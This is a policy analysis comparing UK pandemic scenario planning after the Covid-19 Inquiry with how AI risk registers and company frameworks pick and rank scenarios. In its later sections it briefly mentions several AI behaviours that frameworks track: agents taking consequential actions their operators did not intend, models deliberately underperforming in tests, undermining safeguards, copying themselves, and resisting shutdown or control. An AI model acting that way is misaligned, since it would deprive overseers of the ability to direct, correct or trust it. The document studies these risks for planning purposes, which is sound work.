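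Hallett's November 2025 statement introducing the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* is harsher. She calls February 2020 a "lost month" and finds that all four governments failed to appreciate the danger, even though they knew that in the worst case the virus would infect as many as four in five people and kill a very large number of them.

How ministers read the worst case can be only part of the reason. The government left the European Union on 31 January and reshuffled the Cabinet in mid-February. For ten days that month, Johnson received no notes on the virus, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met to discuss it. Sedwill accepted that there had been optimism bias and described Johnson as an optimistic person. Keith told him the Inquiry had evidence that Johnson thought the virus might be like swine flu. If so, the mild pandemic of 2009 may have made the warnings of 2020 less convincing,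 which would fit Hine's concern about predictions. Sedwill was also a senior participant explaining his own conduct more than three years later, and it is more comfortable to say that the briefing was framed badly than to admit failing to act on it. But the minutes of 29 January and 6 February support his account of what ministers heard.

He suggested that the government look at a range of cases and how likely each is. In national security work, officials had used three: a reasonable worst case, a best case and a minimum acceptable outcome. He warned that too many cases would become unmanageable, and evidence from later in the pandemic supports this. Vallance told Hallett that the government's epidemic modellers became "overwhelmed" by requests for different and very specific scenarios.

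Hallett wants planners to use multiple scenarios during an emergency as well as before one, according to the lesson reproduced by East Devon Watch. Those scenarios would need to include what the government might do. Edmunds said that in early March he and the other modellers were slow to examine lockdown in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable.

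## Do UK assessments still rest on one pandemic scenario?

The national assessment still has a single worst-case pandemic scenario, and the scenario's main figures are the old influenza figures. Officials had already rewritten the pandemic entry once before Hallett recommended a wider range of scenarios in July 2024, and the assessment no longer treats influenza as the only disease that could cause a pandemic. In their own documents, health officials have begun to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

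### The 2022 pandemic entry

In the 2022 NSRA, officials replaced the influenza entry with one called "Pandemic". They explained in the chapter on disease, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease*, that they wanted a more generic scenario than one based on a single disease. The new scenario had an "unassumed transmission route", so planners could not assume that the infection would spread through the air.

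The table compares this entry with the one before it and with the 2025 public register. The 2025 figures come from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026).

| | 2019 assessment | 2022 assessment | 2025 register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Influenza | Any new pathogen | A respiratory disease |
| Share of population ill | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hospital patients | 1,312,000 | About 1.34 million | 1.34 million |
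| Deaths | 820,000 | About 840,000 | 840,000 |
| Mitigation | None | None | None |

The fatality rate is still 2.5%. With half the population ill, 840,000 deaths implies a population of 67.2 million:

67.2 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 840,000

The scenario's death toll has therefore risen by 20,000 since 2019 because the population is 1.6 million larger. The share of patients who need a hospital bed is also unchanged, at 4%. Officials removed influenza from the scenario's name but kept the fatality rate, which they had taken from the 1918 pandemic.

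They also reported in 2022 that a pandemic had become more likely. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the chance as 5 to 25%, a score of 4 out of 5. Influenza scored 3 in 2019, but assessors then looked only two years ahead. They now look five years ahead for natural hazards, which could by itself explain the higher score.

The more useful change in 2022 was to the list of capabilities. The new entry lists "scalable contact tracing", which was missing from the 2019 influenza entry, and procedures to identify and isolate suspected cases. The public register's version, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, also includes scalable testing and border measures. The country lacked these capabilities in early 2020, so the worst gap has closed on paper.

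But nobody could use the scenario to work out how many contact tracers to hire. Like the earlier influenza scenario, it assumes no mitigation, and 33.6 million cases are far too many to trace. "Scalable" means that the system should be able to grow, but doesn't specify how quickly or how far.

### What remained of influenza

The public entry is also less generic than the classified one from 2022. It describes a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which is a contradiction, and bases its worst case on an influenza-like illness. The reason given is that experts think a respiratory pathogen is the most likely cause of the next pandemic, judging by pandemics since 1900. That is a fair reason for choosing a central scenario, and officials chose influenza before 2020 for much the same reason.

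Three other pandemics appear in both versions as "variations": a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus (a family that usually causes mild illness but can attack the nervous system) and a new sexually transmitted infection. The range is much wider than in 2019, when every variant was a form of influenza. But unlike the 2019 variants, which came with death tolls, these three have no figures, so planners learn little from them except that such pandemics are possible.

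Officials kept the second disease entry, for an emerging infection, and made it deadlier. It still has up to 2,000 cases, but a quarter of the patients now die, which raises deaths from 200 to 500. The outbreak lasts between two and six months, with up to 200,000 contacts to trace. Planners can at least estimate a weekly rate from these figures. Spread evenly, 2,000 cases would mean about 77 a week over six months or 230 a week over two. In February 2020, Public Health England could cope with five cases a week.

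The outbreak in this scenario is contained because the virus does not spread easily and patients have visible symptoms by the time they become infectious. Those assumptions fit SARS but not COVID-19. If containment fails, the entry refers readers to the pandemic scenario, which has 16,800 times as many cases. Neither entry describes an epidemic between these two extremes, where mass testing and tracing might decide the outcome.

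### The government's answer to Recommendation 3

In its response to Hallett, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest "in isolation" on a single reasonable worst-case scenario, but it kept the worst case as "the appropriate benchmark for developing generic response capabilities". Departments already had instructions to consider several scenarios when assessing a risk, and the government promised to give those instructions more prominence in future editions.

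It is sensible to use the worst case to set how much capacity the country needs, and the variations to show planners what else might be required. But this is very close to the position that Hammond and Wormald defended, and it has the same weakness. The government checks its preparedness against the worst cases. Officials assessed all 23 of the country's emergency capabilities this way this year, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report issued in July. Such an assessment could miss a shortfall if a variation requires a capability that the worst case does not, or more of a capability than the worst case does.

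In its response, the government also wrote that the NSRA presents forms of a risk separately where they need significantly different planning. Officials had applied this rule to animal diseases in 2022, when they wrote four scenarios, for foot and mouth disease, avian influenza, African swine fever and horse sickness, because each required different plans. Human pandemics still share one entry. The rule should have produced more, because a sexually transmitted pandemic would differ from an airborne one at least as much as swine fever differs from foot and mouth.

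The government made several more specific promises and published an update on them in July 2025 (UK government, 2025). The Cabinet Office reported again a year later.

| Promise, January 2025 | Position in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give variations and extra scenarios more prominence | Review of the NSRA method to begin late in 2025 | Review under way, with changes from 2027 |
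| Make the assumptions behind assessments more explicit | Five groups of outside experts at work, three more to come | Expert panels with independent chairs review updated risks |
| Pilot an assessment based on preparedness instead of likelihood, by 2026 | Work begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering | No mention |

Of its promises, the government has most clearly kept the one on expert panels. Before 2020 the health department could leave out its advisers' warnings without anyone outside noticing. Now people from other fields question each updated entry, and separate groups assess the risk's effects on human welfare, the economy, essential services and vulnerable people. This makes it more likely that somebody will ask what an entry omits, but it doesn't require anyone to write a second scenario.

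The review of the method is relevant to Hallett's first complaint because one of its purposes is to "consider multiple risk-scenarios". The review is late, since the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios in September 2021 and the first changes will come more than five years later. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 report still describes the NSRA and the register as setting out "a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk".

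### The missing pilot

The pilot was the most radical of the three promises. The usual assessment estimates how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Under the approach being piloted, officials would consider a broader range of scenarios and assess how bad each would be and how well the country could respond. By July 2025 the government was recruiting academics and people from industry to advise on how to do this.

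Such an exercise would have dealt with the problem that made the old method fail. If officials had used it in 2019 to examine an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus pandemic and a sexually transmitted one, they would have seen the gaps in drugs, testing and tracing without having to predict which would come first, so the likelihoods would hardly have mattered.

The July 2026 report does not mention the pilot, which the government had undertaken to carry out by 2026. Work on it may be continuing unpublished, or the review of the method may have absorbed it. Some related work has gone ahead. For the first time, a dedicated team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged the findings of the national capabilities assessment. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office also tried out an independent panel to examine the government's readiness for the largest emergencies, and it plans a series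 of them. Both are improvements on the years when no inspectorate checked readiness, but they test whether the country is ready for the scenarios it already has. That was half of the failure in 2020, and the pilot was supposed to help with the other half, the choice of scenarios.

### Five routes of transmission

In its March 2026 pandemic strategy, DHSC asks planners to prepare for five routes by which a disease might spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The department cites HIV, the UK's last major non-respiratory pandemic, which still has no vaccine or cure.

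As Wormald had argued, the route of transmission changes what a government has to do. DHSC had first drafted a response plan for respiratory pandemics, and in 2026 it set out to adapt that plan to the other four routes. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which replaced Public Health England, is reviewing the evidence on protective measures, also starting with the respiratory route. UKHSA had published only its respiratory review when the strategy appeared.

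Planning for five routes of transmission is broader, and it follows the advice that scientists gave Hallett. But influenza and COVID-19 are both respiratory, so if DHSC had adopted the five routes in 2011, it would have put both diseases in the same plan and very probably written that plan with influenza in mind. Planners also need to vary other traits within each route, such as how soon one patient infects the next and whether people spread the disease before they feel ill.

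DHSC no longer bases its targets for the English stockpile of protective equipment on one scenario. The new targets allow for a range of diseases and for transmission without symptoms. DHSC has also committed to testing that could reach the whole population if necessary, and to expandable systems for tracing and community testing. In 2011, the department thought containment was almost certainly impossible. It now accepts that a strong early response will sometimes mean acting on a large scale against an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic.

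The government has made two other commitments because it had to improvise in 2020. Officials are to list protective measures, from better ventilation to advice to stay at home, with the evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of each. They are also drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", due by March 2027, which would let ministers choose the powers needed for a particular disease. The earlier influenza bill lacked some of the powers the government turned out to need.

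The strategy runs to 2030, and DHSC says it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. About £1 billion supports it over the current spending period, which covers health protection in general. Whether the testing and tracing systems will exist at the necessary scale depends on later budgets, the stage at which earlier plans failed.

### Two respiratory pandemics side by side

UKHSA has come closest to what Hallett asked for. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), published in June, is its first comparison of the health emergencies it might face over five years. The assessment covers 22 risks, with separate entries for an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic, and rates these two as the greatest.

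For influenza, it adapted the scenario in the 2025 register. In that scenario, a new strain spreads before anyone can stop it, and 33.5 million people fall ill in several waves over two years. The economy loses £1.9 trillion and children miss 270 million days of school. In the coronavirus scenario, a virus about as severe and infectious as the one that caused COVID-19 reaches a population without immunity. There are 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, but distancing, testing and a vaccine gradually reduce the numbers, which fall significantly after six months.

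The UK now has an official coronavirus pandemic scenario with figures, and one that includes the effect of countermeasures. Edmunds and others had criticised the lack of such estimates. UKHSA also lists isolation and contact tracing among the measures that may help against pandemic influenza, although the World Health Organization advised against routine contact tracing for it in 2019.

The two scenarios are hard to compare, however, for the same reason that the two disease entries of 2019 were. In the influenza scenario nobody manages to slow the disease, whereas in the coronavirus scenario people act to slow it. At a fatality rate of 2.5%, the influenza scenario implies about 840,000 deaths, more than eight times the first-year toll for the coronavirus. In early 2020, estimates for an unmitigated coronavirus epidemic were roughly 330,000 to 520,000 deaths. If neither disease were slowed,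 influenza would be about twice as deadly, so a reader who saw only the two headline totals would badly underrate the coronavirus.

The coronavirus scenario is also mild for a worst case. The UK passed 100,000 COVID-19 deaths in late January 2021, within a year of its first confirmed cases, so UKHSA's worst plausible first year is about as bad as the first year of COVID-19. The agency assumes that an effective vaccine takes around three months to develop and begin distributing, whereas the COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year. Three months may be achievable because scientists have learned a great deal since then, but a second coronavirus scenario with a slower vaccine would show planners how much depends on that assumption.

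UKHSA wrote one worst case for each pandemic and for every other risk in the document except one. No scenario describes a pandemic that spreads by a non-respiratory route, and the agency admits that this may make respiratory diseases look worse by comparison. Future editions may include a sexually transmitted or bloodborne pandemic.

There is also no entry for Disease X. UKHSA thought its method was unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, and expected an unknown disease to behave much like one it had described. Officials made a similar assumption before 2020, when they had only two diseases to choose from. A reasonable match is more likely with 22 risks, but no entry of the right size would match a new pathogen that spread as HIV did. A month later, in the guide to the 2026 register, the government chose Disease X as the first of six risks to explain to readers. It repeated the assumption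 that half the population would fall ill, and added that the true share could be higher or lower.

### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, which the government describes as the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, gave officials a chance to try out the new approach. It ran from September to November 2025, with three main exercise days, and involved thousands of people from all four UK governments, local emergency services and councils, businesses and charities.

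The exercise's designers chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics so that participants could not simply repeat what they had done in 2020. DHSC used the exercise to test a draft of its respiratory plan, which suggests that the invented disease spread at least partly through the air. An unfamiliar disease was a better test of flexibility than another coronavirus would have been. The exercise also partly answers the complaint that no British exercise before 2020 had rehearsed a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new disease.

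DHSC published the early lessons in its strategy. Participants found that decision-making roles were unclear, particularly for local organisations, and that departments needed an agreed way to share out scarce protective equipment. They also needed a better list of critical workers and more information about which protective measures suit each route of transmission and what harm those measures do. Preparatory work on emergency powers proved valuable.

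None of this shows how far testing or tracing could have expanded, or when it would have been overwhelmed. Those figures would show whether the capability gap of 2020 has closed, and they may be in the full report, which the government promised for winter 2026. Officials did not finish acting on most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, which is a reason for caution about what happens next.

### The House of Lords report

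On 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Are we ready?* (2026) that the government appears complacent and the country underprepared. The committee considers current plans largely out of date because each deals with a single emergency, such as a power cut, a cyberattack or a failure of the water supply, and not with several at once or one that sets off another. *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (Harding, 2026) also reports the charge that ministers are squeamish about telling the public about the threats it faces.

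The committee worries mainly about hostile states and fragile supply chains, but the UK's pandemic planning also illustrates its point well. Operation Yellowhammer had already drawn staff away from influenza planning, and an actual no-deal Brexit in spring 2020 would have disrupted medical supplies just as hospitals filled up.

The criticism is a little harsh as a description of the risk assessments. Officials added an analysis of linked risks to the NSRA in 2023, and the 2026 register contains eight linked scenarios. They have also built a digital version of the assessment that shows which effects would compound each other if two emergencies coincided. UKHSA, however, assessed nearly all its risks in isolation. Its one combined scenario is a bad winter in which influenza, COVID-19 and several other infections peak within the same ten weeks and 60,000 more people die than expected.

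Writing more scenarios can only partly meet the committee's objection. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks, which make 3,741 possible pairs, and no government could plan for each. It could instead identify the capabilities that many emergencies would need at the same time, such as hospital beds, soldiers or the few officials who know how to run a crisis. This is another argument for an assessment that starts from capabilities, and so for the pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering.

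The House of Lords National Resilience Committee also thinks the existing strategies overlap and seldom connect. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists its main proposals, including a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a single national strategy with plans that officials would test regularly. Hallett had asked for a similar UK-wide strategy for whole-system emergencies, but in January 2025 the government rejected a single document as "unwieldy" and hard to reconcile with devolution. Governments normally reply to a Lords committee within two months, so ministers should answer by mid-January 2027. The Cabinet Office plans to begin changing how it assesses risks that year.

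## How AI risk registers choose and rank scenarios

An AI risk register is any list of possible harms from AI, with ratings or priorities, that somebody uses to decide what to guard against. Pandemic planners could count past pandemics, but people who assess AI have to choose among harms that mostly haven't happened yet. Governments, regulators, AI companies and researchers all produce registers, and they choose the entries in very different ways.

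### Categories and scenarios

Most AI risk registers list categories of harm, such as cyberattack or loss of control. A scenario is a specific chain of events within a category, with a cause, a target and a result. Planners need that detail to work out what they would have to do.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* contains several scenarios for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the new ones. In one, attackers break into one or more shared data centres and steal data. In another, they plant destructive malware in a water company's control systems, so the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Both have a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths and 400 other casualties. These scores don't show that the first scenario calls for backups and spare computers,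 while the second calls for tankers of drinking water.

The assessment of a broad category can also be based on a single narrow scenario. Anyone who scores "cyberattack", or tests an AI model for it, will picture an example, and the score or test may cover little beyond that example.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides "loss of control", an especially broad category, into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use as the threshold for a national risk. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible. A company could prepare thoroughly for deviations and still have no plan for strict loss of control.

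### AI in the UK's public registers

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are sudden emergencies, which officials score on the grid. Chronic risks, such as climate change, do damage over many years, and officials assess them separately. Officials treat AI as a chronic risk, so it has no score of its own.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 risks, which officials chose by consulting departments and outside experts. One of them, end-to-end encryption, is only a title so far because officials are still reviewing the analysis. They held workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks make others worse, rather than estimating probabilities, which they thought less useful for systemic, lasting problems. The nearest thing to a ranking is a count of these connections, in which threats from hostile states come first. A risk with only one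 connection would come near the bottom, even if that connection were extremely dangerous.

The AI entry covers biased decisions, tampering with training data, disinformation, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, lost jobs and a possible arms race. Officials connect AI to seven other risks, including cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the seven involves an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it. The entry comes closest to describing loss of control in a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures.

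The analysis also has instructions for organisations that want to hold a workshop to write their own scenarios. The instructions are to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short stories about how they might combine, and keep the most challenging. In the example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves. This is a good way to find neglected scenarios because nobody has to estimate a probability first, but the results stay within the organisation that produced them.

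AI affects the scored part of the national register indirectly. At each update, the department responsible for an acute risk has to show how chronic risks such as AI affect it. This should keep the cyberattack entries up to date, but it only changes events already in the register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks in the July edition and links the new cyberattack risks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. None of the seven is about an AI system acting on its own.

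Neither public document has an entry describing a loss of control over AI. The MP Iqbal Mohamed asked for one in February 2026. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise it, but replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The department has not published that register, so outsiders cannot tell how many scenarios it contains, how severe they are or who has to act on them. The classified NSRA may also cover loss of control, since the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

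In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported cases. Most of these were probably deviations by the standards of *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

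Narayan also said that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete in the institute's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. Officials estimate the likelihood of cyberattacks over two years. If task length keeps doubling at that rate, it will grow about 28-fold in that time (2^(24/5) ≈ 28), so an estimate could be badly out of date before the two years end.

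In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed loss of control as a danger to essential services such as hospitals. It announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are organised to handle. The government's public register does not describe such an emergency.

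### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could create "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model could create such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

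Under the code, every signatory has to assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They list the risks their model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of similar models, serious incidents, near misses and information from the EU's AI Office. Then they examine where each risk might come from, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access people give it. They add any risk that still looks systemic to the four named ones.

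The company next writes scenarios for every risk on its combined list, which turns a category such as cyberattack into something it can test. The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, but leaves the company to judge what is appropriate. The company starts from these scenarios when it models how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity.

The code does not rank the risks. For each named risk, the company defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides in advance which are acceptable. For risks the company has identified itself, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. One unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release, so ranking manipulation above or below cyberattack would not change the decision.

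The duty to search is sensible, but companies have little incentive to find a fifth risk, since each added risk brings more testing and perhaps delay. Companies report their scenarios to the AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders can't easily see what a company overlooked. The four named risks will probably get most of the effort, partly because a regulator can quickly check whether a company has covered them.

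### What the companies track

The three largest American developers also have their own frameworks, in which they list the dangerous capabilities they watch for and say what they will do if a model acquires one. Each company revises its framework every year or so. The table compares the EU's four risks with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025).

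| Danger | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Named | No formal threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Named | No | No, removed in 2025 | Yes, added in 2025 |
| AI that automates AI research | Part of loss of control | Yes, within research more broadly | Yes | Yes |
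| AI that resists or undermines control | Named | Yes, as sabotage in high-stakes settings | Under research | Yes, with an exploratory method |

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chooses which risks to track. Each risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability involved. The risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be sudden or impossible to undo.

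These conditions exclude harm that builds up slowly enough for society to respond, and dangers that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI puts some of these unmeasurable dangers on a second list, for research. That list includes models that deliberately underperform in tests, models that undermine safeguards, and models that copy themselves and survive without human help. A danger can move to the main list once it meets the conditions.

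OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. Three months later the EU named harmful manipulation in the code, which OpenAI signed. OpenAI therefore has to assess this risk for European regulators even though its own framework leaves it out.

OpenAI's biological and chemical category has a broad heading but covers quite narrow scenarios. A model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could do the work without people. An accident at a legitimate laboratory that had relied on a model's advice would also be a biological risk, but it fits neither description.

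Google DeepMind staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define the minimum set of capabilities it would need to do so. The first version of the company's framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The third version added manipulation and expanded the approach to models that might resist human control. The published framework mostly lists capability levels and gives much less detail about the scenarios staff used to derive them.

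Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks. In the May 2025 version, it listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but set no threshold for them.

None of the three ranks its categories against one another. Each capability has its own threshold, and when a capability reaches it, the company should have stronger safeguards or security, or a fuller argument that the risk is acceptable. Each company decides whether to add a new category and would bear the cost of adding it.

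### The 2026 expert ranking

Researchers can compare categories without having to act on the result. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

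The list came from earlier work by Peter Slattery and colleagues, who had collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. It is much broader than any company's list, covering environmental harm and unemployment as well as weapons, but it could include only risks that already appeared in a framework.

For each of the 24 risks, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies continued as they were.

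The five most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The first four had average severities between 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5, so the order means very little. The chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6%).

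The experts also rated the risks in a future where practical measures had been taken to reduce them. They still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but put only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competitive dynamics and false information had dropped off the list. A minister's list of the greatest risks would therefore depend on whether it covered the risks as they stand today or those that would remain after sensible precautions.

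It is tempting to combine the figures. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the categories overlap. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same few events account for all 18 figures, the total could be as low as 21.5%, the chance for dangerous capabilities alone. The study doesn't show where the experts' overall estimate lies between these figures, or whether it lies above them.

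The definition of a catastrophe also affects the results. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough for the top level, although the deaths are more than ten times as bad by the UK health department's 2016 valuation of an influenza pandemic. An expert who expected an expensive financial crash could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected mass death. Other registers set very different minimums. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or do more than $1 billion of damage.

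Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe when they rated the same risk, and may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The average rating for "weapons and cyberattacks" therefore combines the scenarios that individual experts had in mind, and doesn't give planners a specific one to prepare for. The researchers published the experts' written reasons, which may be more useful to planners than the ranking.

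The experts had particular trouble rating one entry, the welfare of AI systems. The scale had no measure for harm to an AI system, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left this risk out of their main chart.

The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%, a threshold they chose only for convenience. Even so, the 272 experts, who had read one another's arguments, put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for every risk under the better of the two futures. Their estimates are a good reason to take the whole list seriously, but weak grounds for funding the third risk ahead of the fourth.

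### Searching for hazards before choosing scenarios

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises most AI assessments for covering a selection of commonly cited hazards without stating the reasons for the selection. It proposes searching for hazards first, with a version of the method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely different sequences of failures are to damage a reactor's core. The method has corrected people's intuitions before. In 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, American researchers applied it to reactors and found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large pipe breaks did.

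The search begins with the AI system, and no one has to pick a scenario until later:

1. Assessors describe the system by its aspects. These include its capabilities, the fields it knows about, and its affordances, meaning what its tools and access allow it to do.
2. They go through these aspects and the parts of society that could suffer, and look for hazards connected with each.
3. They trace pathways in both directions, forward from an aspect of the system to possible harm and backward from a harm to whatever could cause it.
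4. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
5. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for whoever decides what to do with the system.

Suppose a company is assessing an agent that can find flaws in software, knows how industrial control systems work, and can use the internet for days without supervision. An assessor who started from the category "cyberattack" would probably imagine a criminal asking the agent for malware. One who went through the aspects would also notice the combination of industrial knowledge and unsupervised access, and would have to consider what the agent might do to a water company by mistake. Working backwards from contaminated water would suggest further routes, such as wrong advice to an engineer. The assessor would decide which of these chains of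 events to study in detail only after identifying them.

A system with 20 capabilities, 20 fields of knowledge and 10 affordances has 4,000 combinations of the three. Assessors cannot check them all, so they have to sample, and they still rely on their judgement about what matters. But they record that judgement, so a reviewer can see which combinations they skipped and why, which is impossible when a company simply announces three categories.

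AI is also harder to analyse part by part than a reactor or a power grid. Engineers can list a grid's generators, lines and transformers and calculate how often each fails. Modern AI models do not divide neatly into parts, and a capable one may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They recommend a generous margin for unknown hazards, which is prudent, though nobody can say how large it should be.

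### The registers compared

The six rows below cover the public documents. The unpublished register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology might belong in its own row.

| Register | How an entry gets in | Basis for ranking | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, 2026 | Departments write scenarios and expert panels review them | Likelihood and impact of each scenario | Which emergencies to prepare for |
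| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Officials consult departments and outside experts | No ranking by harm, only a count of connections between risks | How departments revise their entries for acute risks |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The code names four risks and companies search for others | No ranking; companies judge each risk separately, using scenarios | Whether a company can go ahead with a model |
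| Company frameworks, 2025 and 2026 | The company decides that a capability could lead to severe harm | No ranking; each capability has its own threshold | Which safeguards a model needs |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | The researchers used 24 groups from a review of 74 frameworks | Experts' estimates of the severity of each category | None directly; advice on priorities |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025 | Assessors search through the aspects of a system | Bands of likelihood and severity for each pathway | Whether to develop, release or change a system |

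## Which lessons carry over to AI risk registers

Hallett made no recommendations about AI, so most of what her findings imply for AI risk registers is inference. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), which describes an 18-month search for lessons from other technologies. Its organisers concluded that AI changes how fast existing risks develop and how they interact. They studied nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and military AI, but not how governments plan for pandemics. CETaS and CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) is a guide for British policymakers, and one of the two groups behind it specialises in extreme risks, but it appeared eleven months before Hallett's report.

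The Royal Academy of Engineering provides the closest link on method, because it offered the principles from its NSRA review to any organisation that manages risks, including companies. The arguments below about whether the UK's mistake could recur with AI are therefore inferences, although their facts come from named sources.

### A short list decides where safeguards go

The British experience applies most directly where an entry on a list triggers a safeguard, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table shows, for each of the three areas the company tracks, what it requires once a model reaches the "High" level. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

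| Area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before outside release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required before outside release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

A separate rule requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model can also carry out long tasks without direction. But the list determines most of what staff have to build. If a danger is on neither this list nor OpenAI's second list, which is for research, the framework doesn't require a test, threshold or safeguard for it, though the company might still act under its other policies.

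OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track also resemble a British mistake. British officials wrote no scenario for the outbreaks their advisers could not quantify, and OpenAI tracks only the dangers it can measure. It puts the others on a research list, which is better than leaving them out but mostly leads to more research.

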